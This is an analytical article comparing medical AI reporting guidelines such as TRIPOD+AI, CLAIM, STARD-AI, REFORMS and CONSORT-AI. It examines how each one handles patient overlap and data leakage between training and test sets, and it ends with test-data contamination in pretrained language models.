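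The check works only if authors count patients. The form uses the word "participants", but people who work with images often count images, and the bullet about individuals is again only in the expanded checklist. The check also fails for cross-validation unless authors give the number of patients in each fold, because every patient is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another. For those studies, the bullet under 12c is the only request that would reveal overlap.

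### Studies that only test an existing model

TRIPOD+AI labels each item D for studies that develop a model, E for studies that evaluate an existing one, or both. Items 12a and 12c are labeled only D. Collins and colleagues apply all items to a study that does both, so a paper with its own training and test sets must follow 12a and 12c. A team that tests someone else's model on its own patients can skip these two items, along with the bullets about individuals in more than one partition.

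The items that do apply to such a team do not require it to report patient overlap. Besides items 5a and 16, item 20c requires a comparison of the new patients with the original ones, but only of how their characteristics are distributed. Item 12g covers how the team obtained the model's predictions. Item 12f covers changes to the model, such as refitting it to local patients. A team that refits the model on some of its patients and tests it on the others has made a new split, but the bullets under 12f require only details of the refitting method. Item 21 requires the number of patients in the new data, which does not show how many of them were also in the developers' data. Only the glossary rules out such overlap.

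Such overlap is unlikely when the new patients come from a distant hospital. But in 2015 Collins and colleagues also counted a study as external validation if the same investigators tested a model on patients from a later period. Patients who return to the hospital may then be in both datasets. Item 5b requires the dates of data collection, so readers can see that the periods differ, but not whether any patients are in both datasets. Tests on public datasets carry a similar risk when one dataset includes images from another.

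There may be a good reason not to ask evaluators to confirm that none of their patients were in the training data. The developer, possibly a company, may have the only list of training patients, so an outside team couldn't check for overlap. The guideline could still have required these teams to report this.

### Data from several hospitals

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents a companion checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, for studies that combine data from several hospitals, regions or earlier studies. Patients at the same hospital tend to be more alike than patients at different hospitals, partly because the same staff give them similar care. A model may therefore perform well at some hospitals and badly at others. The checklist has 19 main items, and TRIPOD+AI refers authors to it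 in items 12d and 23b.

TRIPOD-Cluster does not cover patient overlap, although images of one patient also resemble each other. Debray and colleagues explicitly exclude clustering that comes from repeated measurements of the same person.

With data from several hospitals, researchers can train a model on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on each. This is called internal-external cross-validation, and the expanded checklist mentions it as one reason for partitioning data. It keeps a patient's records together if the patient attended only one hospital. Patients who attended two may have a different identifier at each, which makes overlap harder to rule out. This could be a considerable problem in a large dataset such as the one used for QRISK3, a cardiovascular risk model, with records of about 10.5 million patients from 1,309 general practices.

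### The specimen sentence under TRIPOD+AI

The sentence "Images were randomly divided into training (80%) and test (20%) sets" meets most of item 12a because it describes how the data were split and what each part was used for. It also gives a method of internal validation, as item 12c requires. An author could enter its page number beside both items on the checklist, and an editor could object only that it doesn't mention sample size. Item 21 would still require the number of participants in each set. If the authors counted patients, a reader could find any overlap by adding up the figures.

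The sentence falls well short of the expanded checklist because it gives no reason for the split and does not confirm that leakage was avoided. Adding "All images from one patient went to the same set" would confirm that no patient appears in more than one set. It would not quite confirm that there was no leakage of any kind, because researchers who split by patient may still have selected predictors using the whole dataset.

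TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts. It requires authors to report the number of participants and, in development studies, the method of internal validation, but not whether they split the data by patient.

### Is a request outside the form enough?

The guideline sets out what to report, not how to do the study, and Collins and colleagues refer readers to PROBAST and its successor, PROBAST+AI, for judgements of quality. This division is sensible because authors have less reason to conceal a poor split if admitting to it doesn't breach the guideline. The glossary is a partial exception, since it includes a rule about method: test data should have no participants in common with training data.

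The division of labour works only if authors disclose the split, and they can easily miss a request that is not on the form. Collins and colleagues recommend submitting a template with the paper, but it contains only the form's items, so an editor who checks the paper against it will not notice the omission either.

In the guideline's defence, the bullets are part of it. Collins and colleagues describe the expanded checklist as detailing the recommendations for each item, and a form that included every bullet would be too long for many authors to fill in carefully. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published online in December 2025, presents a 136-element tool for scoring how fully papers follow the guideline, based on both the expanded checklist and the form. A paper could therefore satisfy an editor who checks the form and still lose points from researchers who score it later.

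However, length is a weak reason to leave patient overlap off the form. Item 12a would be only slightly longer if it used "whether and how", as the expanded checklist does, instead of "whether", and added a few words on whether any patient is in more than one partition. That seems worthwhile, given how much overlap can inflate a result.

A full explanatory paper could also draw attention to the request. In 2024 Collins and colleagues said they were preparing one and that the 2015 explanatory paper would serve in the meantime. In late May 2026 the EQUATOR Network was still telling authors to use the 2015 paper until the new one was available, and the new one does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The 2015 paper explains the old checklist, so it has no entry for item 12a. The expanded checklist, subtitled "Explanation & Elaboration Light", therefore remains the group's most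 detailed guidance on leakage in TRIPOD+AI.

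## CLAIM and STARD-AI, the guidelines for imaging and diagnostic accuracy

Three guidelines, TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and STARD-AI, can apply to a model that detects disease in images. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers AI studies of medical images. STARD-AI covers studies that measure how accurately an AI system detects a condition, whatever data the system uses. Since 2020, CLAIM has had a checklist item on the level at which data are split, but STARD-AI, published in 2025, has no such item.

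A researcher who trains a model to find root fractures on dental X-rays could use either CLAIM or STARD-AI. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) treats CLAIM as the main guideline for most studies in that field other than clinical trials, and suggests adding STARD-AI or TRIPOD+AI when a study has several aims. STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI also overlap. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021), the plan for STARD-AI, directs researchers to TRIPOD if their main product is a model that gives each person a probability of developing a condition, but many image classifiers produce a probability too. Researchers therefore often have a choice of guideline, which affects how much they must disclose about the data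 split.

### An item for the level

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Mongan, Moy and Kahn, 2020) listed 42 items, three of them under "Data Partitions". Item 19 covered the sample size, and item 20 covered how authors assigned data to partitions and in what proportions. Item 21 was "Level at which partitions are disjoint (e.g., image, study, patient, institution)".

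Partitions are disjoint at the image level if no image is in more than one of them, but different images of the same patient may still be in different partitions. They are disjoint at the patient level if no patient is in more than one partition. Readers can therefore tell from the stated level whether patients may overlap.

An image belongs to a series, a series to a study (one examination) and a study to a patient, so partitions that share no patient also share no study, series or image. Separating partitions at a lower level does not rule out shared patients. "Study level" is probably the answer most likely to mislead a hurried reader because it sounds thorough, but a patient with chest X-rays in March and September has two studies, which may go to different partitions.

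Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) published the current version, which has 44 items, in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They recruited 73 doctors, AI scientists, editors and statisticians to rate the old items and suggest new ones, and 72 completed both rounds. The item on the level of data splitting is now number 20. The form no longer includes its examples and reads only "Level at which partitions are disjoint", so an author who doesn't know what "disjoint" means, or which levels to choose from, must look up the explanation.

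The explanation lists patient, series and image as examples of levels. It also adds advice that was not on the old form: sets of medical images "generally should be disjoint at the patient level or higher". This is a rule about how to do a study, which is unusual in a reporting guideline. It isn't very strict, because "generally" allows exceptions and an author who split by image can still complete item 20 by saying so.

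The phrase "or higher" refers to splitting by institution, which keeps patients apart only if nobody attended hospitals in different partitions. In a city where people move between hospitals, this split may leave a few patients on both sides.

Authors who use the 2024 form mark each item "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable". Tejani and colleagues encourage them to give page and line numbers for a "Yes" and a reason for the other two answers. This makes an omission easier to spot than under TRIPOD+AI, whose template has no line for the level of the split. A reviewer can use the line number beside item 20 to find how the researchers split their images. This works only if authors fill in the form honestly and someone checks it, and Tejani and colleagues note that studies have found variable adherence to the first version.

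Item 20 would have helped with the earlier version of the brain tumour study by Duong and colleagues. They could in good faith have given the general confirmation about leakage in the TRIPOD+AI supplement, but they could not have written "patient level". Asking for the level gets a definite answer, which doesn't depend on whether researchers have thought of a particular kind of leakage.

However, the item does not require authors to explain how they know the answer. A team that downloads a dataset described as "split by patient" may repeat the description without checking it.

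### Other CLAIM items that bear on the split

According to the explanation of Item 19, "How data were assigned to partitions", authors should describe the training, tuning and test sets, give and justify their proportions, and report any systematic differences between them. The explanation also recommends that authors who use an open dataset use its established split, so that readers can compare results across papers, and that authors who share a dataset supply a split.

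The advice on established splits makes sense for comparing models, but it can conflict with the advice on separating patients, as it does for the split supplied with version 2 of the Kermany retinal dataset, which has heavy patient overlap. Overlap also occurred more recently in a dataset of radiology reports released for a competition by Stanford AIMI, a university centre for AI in medicine. The Hugging Face user sthyland reported in *Split by patient and not study?* that many patients in one part of the dataset had examinations in both the training and tuning sets. The organisers replied that they had not split the data by patient. They added that this part, with 109,792 reports, supplied nothing to the test set, so the overlap there could distort the choice of a model but not its final score.

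Authors who use such a dataset can keep the official split and report under item 20 that it is disjoint only at the study or image level, or they can make a new patient-level split and lose the comparison with earlier papers. It is better to do both and publish the two scores side by side, which would also show how much the overlap had inflated the earlier results.

Item 2 covers the abstract. The form requires only a summary of the design, methods, results and conclusions, but the explanation adds the partitions and the level of splitting, "eg, patient- or image-level". TRIPOD+AI's checklist for abstracts has nothing comparable. The addition matters because many people read only the abstract. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, write that doctors could conceivably base some decisions on an abstract alone, for instance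 when they can't access the full paper. If the abstract reports an accuracy of 97% and an "image-level split", such a reader at least has a reason to doubt the figure.

Item 32, on evaluation with internal data, is new as a separate item. Its explanation calls on authors to document whether the model performs consistently on the training set and the internal test set. Researchers usually make this comparison to detect overfitting, since a model that has memorised its training data does much worse on new data. Patient overlap hides overfitting because the test images resemble the training images, so the two scores are close. Consistency under item 32 is reassuring only if the paper reports a patient-level split under item 20.

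Item 33 covers external testing, which Tejani and colleagues define as testing on a completely external dataset, such as one from another institution. Authors who did no external testing should say so and justify the omission. The item's explanation does not cover patients who appear in both the external data and the training data. The teams that trained on version 2 of the Kermany dataset and tested on version 3 could have described version 3 under item 33 without mentioning that both are releases of one collection. Item 20 might not have revealed their shared origin either, because authors would naturally apply it only to the partitions of their own dataset.

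Item 36 (item 34 in 2020) requires the demographic and clinical characteristics of the cases in each partition. If the table counts patients, readers can check the answer to item 20 by adding up the partitions and comparing the sum with the total, as with item 21 of TRIPOD+AI. But a "case" may be an examination, and item 35 lets authors report the number included in the study as patients, examinations or images.

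CLAIM is weaker on leakage that does not involve patients. Authors describe how they processed the images (item 9) and how they added altered copies to the training data (item 25), but neither item's explanation requires them to say whether they did this before or after splitting. The 2024 version also excludes radiomics, the study of numerical features calculated from images. Item 18 of a separate scoring tool for radiomics specifies that the split should come before any processing.

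### A list for tests that do not learn

STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, dates from 2003 and was written for medical tests of every kind. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it into a list of 30 items. In the revision, "index test" means the test under evaluation, and "reference standard" means the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition.

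Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a new blood test detects heart attacks. It gives the test to a few hundred people with chest pain, compares each result with the reference standard and counts the errors. The test's chemistry is already fixed and does not learn from patients, so there is no training set that could share patients with the study. None of the 30 items in STARD 2015 mentions training, tuning or test sets, and a study like this does not need them to.

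The closest parallel to patient overlap in STARD is the choice of a cut-off, the value above which a result counts as positive. Under item 12a, authors state the cut-off and whether they chose it in advance. Cohen and colleagues explain that researchers who try several cut-offs on their data and keep the best one are likely to report accuracy that is too high, especially in a small study. In effect, these researchers learn one number from the same patients they test it on. An image model learns millions of numbers from its training patients, so testing it on those patients is a much larger version of the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues, who were writing about tests in general, do not make this connection.

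Sounderajah and colleagues had begun to adapt STARD 2015 to AI by January 2020, when they searched the literature for possible items. They thought that it left readers unsure how researchers had prepared data and developed models, partly because the meaning of "validation" shifted. When they published their plan in 2021, a panel was already rating candidate items on topics that included "dataset partition". An item would go to a final meeting if at least 75% of the panel rated it important or very important. They expected to release the result in the third quarter of 2021, but it appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 15 September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's record of *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). During those four years, imaging researchers had CLAIM, but those working on diagnosis from sound or blood results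 had no AI edition of STARD.

STARD-AI has 40 items. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, in a copy that one research team filled in for its own study, includes a new group of four items on the dataset, covering the source of the data, the people who labelled them, the devices and software, and the acquisition and processing steps. Item 15b covers data splitting and requires authors to describe how they developed the test, including any training, validation, testing and external evaluation, with sample sizes. Since the item lists "validation" and "testing" as separate stages, "validation" presumably means tuning. Three items in the checklist use "validation", a term that Tejani and colleagues had advised authors to avoid the year before.

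| Subject | CLAIM 2024, on the form | CLAIM 2024, added in the explanation | STARD-AI, on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2: summary of design, methods, results and conclusions | Partitions and level of splitting | 2: structured summary of the same four things |
| Division of the data | 19: how data were assigned to partitions | Proportions, with reasons; differences between partitions | 15b: how the test was developed, with sample sizes |
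| Level of the split | 20: level at which partitions are disjoint | Generally patient level or higher | No item |
| Size of the test | 21: intended sample size | How authors determined the size of the test set | 22: intended sample size and how authors determined it |
| Make-up of each set | 36: demographic and clinical characteristics | Sources of potential bias | 25: demographic, clinical and technical characteristics |
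| External data | 33: testing on external data | A justification if there was none | 29: how the external data differ from the other sets |

The STARD-AI form, as this team reproduced it, has no item on patient overlap or on the level at which the data are split. The omission is unlikely to come from ignorance of the issue, since Gary Collins co-wrote STARD-AI and his group had published the TRIPOD+AI bullets on leakage in 2024.

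Two items come close to covering patient overlap. Item 7 requires authors to list their eligibility criteria "at both participant level and data level". They might exclude children at the participant level and blurred images at the data level. These criteria can show readers that a participant may have supplied several images, which makes overlap possible. Item 29 applies to external evaluation "on an independent dataset" and requires an assessment of how that dataset differs from the others. An author who made this comparison properly would probably notice if the external dataset contained some of the training images. But the checklist does not define "independent", and a difference in average age or scanners does not show whether the datasets share patients.

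### Filling in both forms for the same study

The specimen sentence, "Images were randomly divided into training (80%) and test (20%) sets," satisfies the wording of CLAIM item 19, though under the item's explanation the authors should also justify the 80/20 ratio and account for a tuning set. Whether it satisfies item 20 is less clear. An author might argue that "Images" implies the split was made at the image level, but a strict reviewer would reply that the word may only be the unit in which the authors counted. Either way, the reviewer can cite item 20 when asking for a clearer statement, and "All images from one patient went to the same set" would settle the question.

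Under item 15b of STARD-AI, the only obvious fault is that the sentence gives percentages instead of sample sizes. For the hypothetical dataset of 1,000 patients with four images each, a paper could report 3,200 training images and 800 test images, and item 15b would be complete. If the images had been assigned at random image by image, not patient by patient, about 590 patients would be in both sets, and the form would still be complete.

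Item 25 might still reveal a split by image. Authors usually report age and sex per patient, and patients with images in both sets would be counted twice, so the patient counts in the table could add up to far more than 1,000. But if a team averaged age over images, the table would show 3,200 and 800, which add up to the 4,000 images, so the overlap would not be visible. A team that split by patient could say so, but the form doesn't require it and would give no credit for it.

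The simplest solution for an imaging study is to fill in both forms, as Barioni and colleagues suggest for studies with several aims. They list data partitioning as a strength of CLAIM, and data origin and external evaluation as strengths of STARD-AI. CLAIM is the better choice for authors who have time for only one form and want readers to be able to judge the data split.

### Whether a general guideline needs a specific item

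One argument for leaving the level of the data split out of STARD-AI is that the guideline has to cover scans, pathology slides and health records, and a term like "series level" means nothing for a blood result. In many studies each person supplies one record, so the question wouldn't apply. In 2015, Bossuyt and colleagues defended a single list for all tests, arguing that authors, reviewers and editors would accept it more readily than separate lists for imaging, biochemistry and other fields. They regarded their items as a minimum and invited others to write more detailed extensions.

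Length is also a fair concern, because authors who already skip items may skip more if the list grows. Studies of the 2003 list found that papers reported on average only 1.4 more items after it appeared, a gain that Bossuyt and colleagues themselves call modest.

These arguments support general wording, but not omitting patient overlap. CLAIM's phrase "Level at which partitions are disjoint" would suit voice recordings or clinical notes equally well. STARD-AI already distinguishes participants from data in item 7, and it could have covered overlap by adding a few words to item 15b, such as "and whether any participant contributed data to more than one set". Researchers with one record per person could answer in a word, and those who follow the same patients over time, with models that legitimately learn from earlier records, could say so.

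The omission matters most outside imaging. Kahn's editorial *Staking our CLAIM*, which introduced the first version of CLAIM, recommended it to pathologists, dermatologists, ophthalmologists and others who work with images, as well as for language processing of imaging reports. Researchers who diagnose from speech or brain waves have no such guideline, yet the largest inflation in recent experiments came from speech, in the depression study by Yeh and colleagues. The team that filled in the STARD-AI form had also worked with sound, which it analysed in short "three-strike windows". If each participant supplied several windows, readers would need to know whether all of one person's windows went to the same set, but the form had no line for reporting this.

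## Machine learning checklists and guidelines for clinical trials

Researchers who diagnose from sound or blood results have no equivalent of CLAIM, but they can use several general checklists by machine learning specialists. Of these, MI-CLAIM (2020), which the EQUATOR Network lists as a guideline for clinical AI modelling, is aimed at medicine. *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) is for biologists, and *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is for any science that uses machine learning. CLEAR (2023) and METRICS (2024) cover radiomics, which CLAIM excludes.

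All five have an entry on separating training and test data, but the entries differ in how much authors must supply. Authors may have to describe how they divided the data, confirm that the parts are separate, or demonstrate that they are.

| Checklist | Wording of the entry | What it requires | Patients on the form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLAIM | "The independence between training and test sets has been proven in the paper" | Demonstration | No |
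| DOME | "Are the training and test sets independent? How was this enforced" | Confirmation and description | No |
| REFORMS, 6a | Justification that processing and modelling steps "only use information from the training dataset" | Demonstration, by argument | No |
| REFORMS, 6b | "Methods to address dependencies or duplicates between the training and test datasets" | Description | Yes, as an example |
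| CLEAR | "Data split methodology" | Description | No |
| METRICS | "Proper data partitioning process" | Nothing from authors; a reviewer scores the study | No |

### MI-CLAIM and DOME

MI-CLAIM has the most demanding wording. The text published with the checklist explains this by naming overfitting and information leakage as the strongest causes of poor performance on new data. One of its examples of leakage is a person with one record in the training set and another in the test set. Under MI-CLAIM, researchers should set the test patients aside at the start, test the final model on them once, and document how they kept information about these patients out of every earlier step. Cross-validation does not count as a replacement for a separate test set.

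But MI-CLAIM does not define what counts as proof. A team could prove that no patient is in both sets by publishing code that compares the two lists of patient identifiers, or at least by giving patient counts that add up to the total. The form has room only for a page number, and for a note if the item is incomplete. One team filed a completed copy, *The MI-CLAIM checklist*, with a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, and entered "6-7" beside the item on independence. It cited the same two pages for how the model handles changes in the data, so it may have taken "independence" to mean testing on data from elsewhere. An editor would have to read the pages to find out.

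The text also includes an example statement on model selection, which begins by reporting that the researchers randomly divided their samples into three sets in a 60:20:20 ratio. Like the specimen sentence examined earlier, it does not specify the level at which the data were split, and "samples" is even vaguer than "images". The example illustrates tuning rather than separation, but authors who copy it will still leave out the detail that MI-CLAIM treats as critical elsewhere.

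DOME (Data, Optimization, Model, Evaluation) is a list of questions that authors answer in a supplementary file. Walsh and colleagues came from a machine learning group within ELIXIR, a European organisation for biological data, and did not set out to cover clinical uses. Their example of enforcing independence comes from protein research, where scientists remove sequences until no two are more than a set percentage identical. The same reasoning applies to medicine, since proteins with a common ancestor resemble each other much as two scans of one patient do, but clinical researchers would have to make that connection themselves.

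DOME's advice on splitting data could mislead clinical researchers. Walsh and colleagues recommend dividing the data randomly into parts that do not overlap, so that a model is not tested on data it has memorised. A hospital team that followed this literally might shuffle its images one by one, which could put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Walsh and colleagues do warn soon afterwards that overlap is "particularly troublesome" in biology and that each field has its own way of handling it.

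DOME requires stronger evidence. It separates requirements from recommendations, and the requirements include independent training and test sets, a clear statement that test data were not used in tuning or processing, and release of the data with the exact splits. Anyone with the splits and patient identifiers can check for patient overlap directly. Privacy rules will often prevent hospitals from publishing their records, but a team could still release a list of coded patient numbers for each partition.

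### The leakage questions in REFORMS

REFORMS has 32 questions in eight modules, and one module is entirely about leakage. *REFORMS* (2024), the version in *Science Advances*, describes it as the consensus of 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. They drew on the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, the 2020 version of CLAIM and a checklist from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

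Two of the 19, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had earlier surveyed leakage and found that it affected hundreds of papers in 17 fields. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, they partly blamed reporting checklists, which they thought did not address the problem. That criticism was harsh on MI-CLAIM and on CLAIM, which already had its item on the level at which data are split, but it described fields outside medicine more fairly.

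Under question 6a, authors must justify that they used only training data when they processed the data and built the model, for instance by explaining that they split the data first. A justification is more useful than the bare confirmation in the TRIPOD+AI supplement because readers can check the reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues cite 21 papers on predicting premature birth in which researchers oversampled before splitting the data. They had too few premature births, so they copied existing cases or generated similar ones, which made the test set artificially similar to the training set. Several of the papers reported near-perfect accuracy.

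Question 6b covers patient overlap, and the form gives an example in brackets: "different samples from the same patients are kept in the same dataset partition". In its guidelines, *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, adds that authors should report whether the dataset has dependencies or duplicates and, if so, how they dealt with them. This removes the ambiguity that a missing confirmation leaves under TRIPOD+AI, because a team with one image per patient would report that.

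The question also covers datasets assembled from other datasets, which may contain the same data twice, as the merged brain tumour collections do. Duong and colleagues at first dealt with duplicates but not with patient overlap, so they could have truthfully answered the part of 6b about duplicates and stopped there. The example about patients might have prompted them to consider patient overlap too.

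Question 6b covers only training and test sets, so a team with the same patients in its training and tuning sets would have nothing to report under it. The TRIPOD+AI supplement covers all partitions. Answers to 6b are also hard to check by comparing patient counts. The guidelines require the number of distinct patients as well as the number of records (10,000 rows from 5,000 patients, in their example), but only for the whole dataset. For each partition, question 5c requires the number of samples, not of patients.

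Question 6c covers predictors that reveal the outcome, and authors must justify that each predictor is "legitimate for the task at hand and does not lead to leakage". Kapoor and colleagues cite a prominent model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it, which a doctor assessing a new patient would not know. Authors can defend a group of predictors with one argument, which is practical for health records with hundreds of variables but makes it easier to miss one that leaks the outcome. The question is less useful for images, where the inputs are pixels and features such as a ruler beside a lesion were never selected as predictors.

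The REFORMS team also filled in the form for a 2019 study of racial bias in an algorithm that American hospitals use to select patients for extra care. The completed form, *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, shows why a separate question on patients is useful. The study's main sample had 49,618 patients and 100,009 patient-years (each is one person's data for one calendar year), or about two records per patient. Under question 5a, the team quotes the study as having "randomly divide[d] all patient-years" into a training set of two thirds and a test set of one third. Read literally, this is a split by record. If a test record came from a patient with two records, there would then be a 67% chance that the other record was in the training set.

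Under 6b, however, the team answers that each patient can be in only one of the two sets, and cites the same page of the study's appendix. The quotation under 5a has words missing, which may have mentioned patients. Someone who read only the answer to 5a would probably have misunderstood how the data were split.

REFORMS is less strict in practice than its wording suggests. Its template is labelled a beta version, and Kapoor and colleagues let authors and peer reviewers decide which items are relevant to a study. Authors may skip an item if they justify doing so. The checklist is meant to supplement each field's own guidelines, so a clinical team would still need TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM.

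### Two tools for radiomics

CLEAR is a reporting checklist, and its item on data splitting requires only a description of the method. METRICS is a tool for scoring study quality, closer in purpose to PROBAST+AI. The explanation of its item on partitioning sets a standard for how to conduct the study, which the other four mostly do not. It calls for researchers to split the data by patient before any processing, so that each person's scans stay together. A reviewer can therefore mark down a team that split by scan, even if the team reported this openly.

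### Trials and early clinical use

The checklists above are for studies that test a model on data already collected, while three others cover models in use with patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which extends the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI system and compare the two groups' outcomes. SPIRIT-AI extends the standard guideline for trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial begins. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which covers the stage between computer testing and large trials, according to *Black box no more*,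 a review of frameworks for governing medical AI.

None of the three has an item on patient overlap, and they differ in how much they require about the training data:

- CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general trial guideline, none of them on the data from which the model learned. Authors must report the version of the algorithm, the eligibility criteria for both participants and input data, and how they fitted the system into each trial site. The explanation of the last item extends to changes made at a site, such as fine-tuning the algorithm on local data, but not to whose data these were.
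- The *SPIRIT-AI checklist* begins with the title, which must indicate that the trial involves AI and specify the type of model. A later item requires the existing evidence for the system, which can include its development and earlier tests. A reader could follow the references to the original paper and look there for the split.
- DECIDE-AI comes closest. Authors must describe the characteristics of the patients on whom the algorithm was trained, or refer readers to a source that does. Characteristics such as average age can show that the trial's patients differ from the training patients, but not that they are different people.

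The lack of an item on overlap is reasonable for most trials. Developers usually finish the model before the trial enrolls patients, so the scans and test results collected in the trial did not exist when the model was trained. Recruiting new patients separates the data more reliably than splitting a dataset with a program, and no one has to match identifiers.

### How overlap can return in a trial

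Data collected during a trial can come from patients whose earlier records were used to train the model. This can happen if the hospital helped to develop the model, or if the trial team tuned a purchased model on the hospital's own records to suit its scanners. Some participants, especially those with a chronic disease, will have attended the hospital before the trial.

The earlier hypothetical model was right on 95% of images from patients it had seen and 75% of images from new patients. If 30% of trial participants had records in its training data, it would be right on 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 75% = 81% of images, 6 points above its accuracy on new patients. Randomisation would not correct this. It would spread those participants evenly between the two groups, but only one group would receive care guided by the model, so any benefit from the extra accuracy would count in the model's favour.

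How much patient overlap between training and test data matters depends on the disease and on where the model will be used. A patient's old scans help the model most when the diagnosis hasn't changed, as with Parkinson's disease, and much less for a new infection. The trial result may be accurate for the hospital that ran it if that hospital keeps treating many of the same people, which is Varoquaux's point about intended use. The result would be too optimistic for a hospital that buys the model without retraining it, because none of its patients would be in the training data.

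Trial teams could address patient overlap with little effort by excluding people whose records were used in training or tuning, or by reporting the model's accuracy separately for returning and new patients. Authors could report such an exclusion under the eligibility items in CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, but neither guideline prompts them to consider one. If a company trained the model elsewhere and will not share its patient list, the team can at least report whether the trial site supplied any of the training data.

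### Which of these documents journals use

GigaScience Press, which adopted DOME, is the clearest case of a publisher building a machine learning checklist into its work. It first used DOME's questions to decide which machine learning papers to send to reviewers, and later added an online form and a public registry. *DOME Registry* (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which authors answer the questions online when they submit a paper, reviewers see the answers through a private link, and the journal publishes the answers after review.

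The registry also gives each paper a score, the number of valid answers divided by the number of questions. The software counts a field as skipped if it is empty or marked "No". A team that answers "No" when asked whether its training and test sets are independent therefore loses credit, while a team that writes "we split the images at random" may well get it. Attafi and colleagues call the score a preliminary measure, and it is close to useless for judging a data split.

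Reviewers seem to use MI-CLAIM more than study authors do. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, a systematic review, used it to score how fully papers reported their methods. None of the included studies reported following MI-CLAIM, although 17 of them appeared after its release. Only two reported following any standard. Both used STARD, and one also used CLAIM. *The Reporting Quality of Machine Learning Studies on Pediatric Diabetes Mellitus* also used MI-CLAIM to score studies.

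Kapoor and colleagues suggest that journals require REFORMS at submission, and the EQUATOR Network lists it, but there is little sign that journals require it. CONSORT-AI is better placed for adoption because many medical journals already require the general CONSORT checklist for trials. Published trials tend to report most of the AI items in CONSORT-AI.

The number of checklists may discourage editors from requiring one. Klement and El Emam (2023) argue in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* that having so many makes it hard for authors to choose and for editors to set consistent requirements. They merged 17 of the better checklists into a list of 37 items and found that none of the 17 covered all 37. Their list is more complete, but it also adds to the number of checklists.

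## Language models and other pretrained models

Many clinical studies now use a model that someone else trained. A hospital team may put questions to a commercial chatbot, or it may take a model that a company pretrained on a vast amount of text or images and fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of local records. Either way, the team controls at most part of the data the model learned from, and its description of its data split covers only that part.

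If a team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the records of 800 patients and tests it on 200 others from the same hospital, a patient-level split guarantees that none of the 200 are among the 800. A fair test also requires that none of the 200 were in the model's pretraining data, which a patient-level split doesn't ensure. A team that only questions a finished chatbot has no training set, so it could truthfully report that no patient is in more than one partition even if the test patients were in the pretraining data.

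Researchers use "contamination" to mean the presence of test material in a model's training data. The term covers more than patient overlap. For example, if the training data included a web page with an exam question and its answer, the model's score on that question is unreliable even though no patient is involved.

### How test data end up in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, where medical exam questions often appear with their answers and case reports with the final diagnosis. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research*, assume that these models have trained on almost all public datasets. Their checklist, MI-CLAIM-GEN, revises the MI-CLAIM form for models that generate text or images. Case reports can cause patient overlap that researchers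 cannot prevent by splitting their own data. If a team tests a chatbot on the history of a man whose case a journal published in 2019, the model's training data may already include his diagnosis.

Many studies risk testing a language model on data it was trained on. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 papers on language models in radiology from November 2022 to December 2024. Test cases came from public data in 99 papers (40.2%) and from real hospital data in 102 (41.5%). The 40.2% is the share of papers at risk, and the share actually contaminated may be lower. Suh and colleagues noted that test data might have been in a model's training data, but they did not record whether each paper's authors had considered this.

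Public hospital datasets create a similar problem for models built specifically for medicine. MIMIC, a family of databases of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, is a popular source for both pretraining and testing. Miao and colleagues include a sample model card, a one-page summary of a model, for an imaginary system called Sepsis-GPT, which was pretrained on clinical notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV and then fine-tuned on 50,000 emergency visits. Another team could fine-tune such a model on some MIMIC patients and test it on others, but the pretraining data would already have included the test patients' notes, many of which state the diagnosis. A careful reader could spot this problem because the card names the pretraining data. However, the card counts the fine-tuning data in visits and does not state whether any of those patients were also among the 1,000 in the internal test.

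Image models can have the same flaw, though the effect may be smaller. Developers often pretrain them without labels, for instance by hiding part of an X-ray and training the model to fill it in. If the pretraining data include a test patient's X-ray, the model has seen that patient's anatomy but not the diagnosis. If the developer also paired each X-ray with the radiologist's report, the model has in effect seen the diagnosis too.

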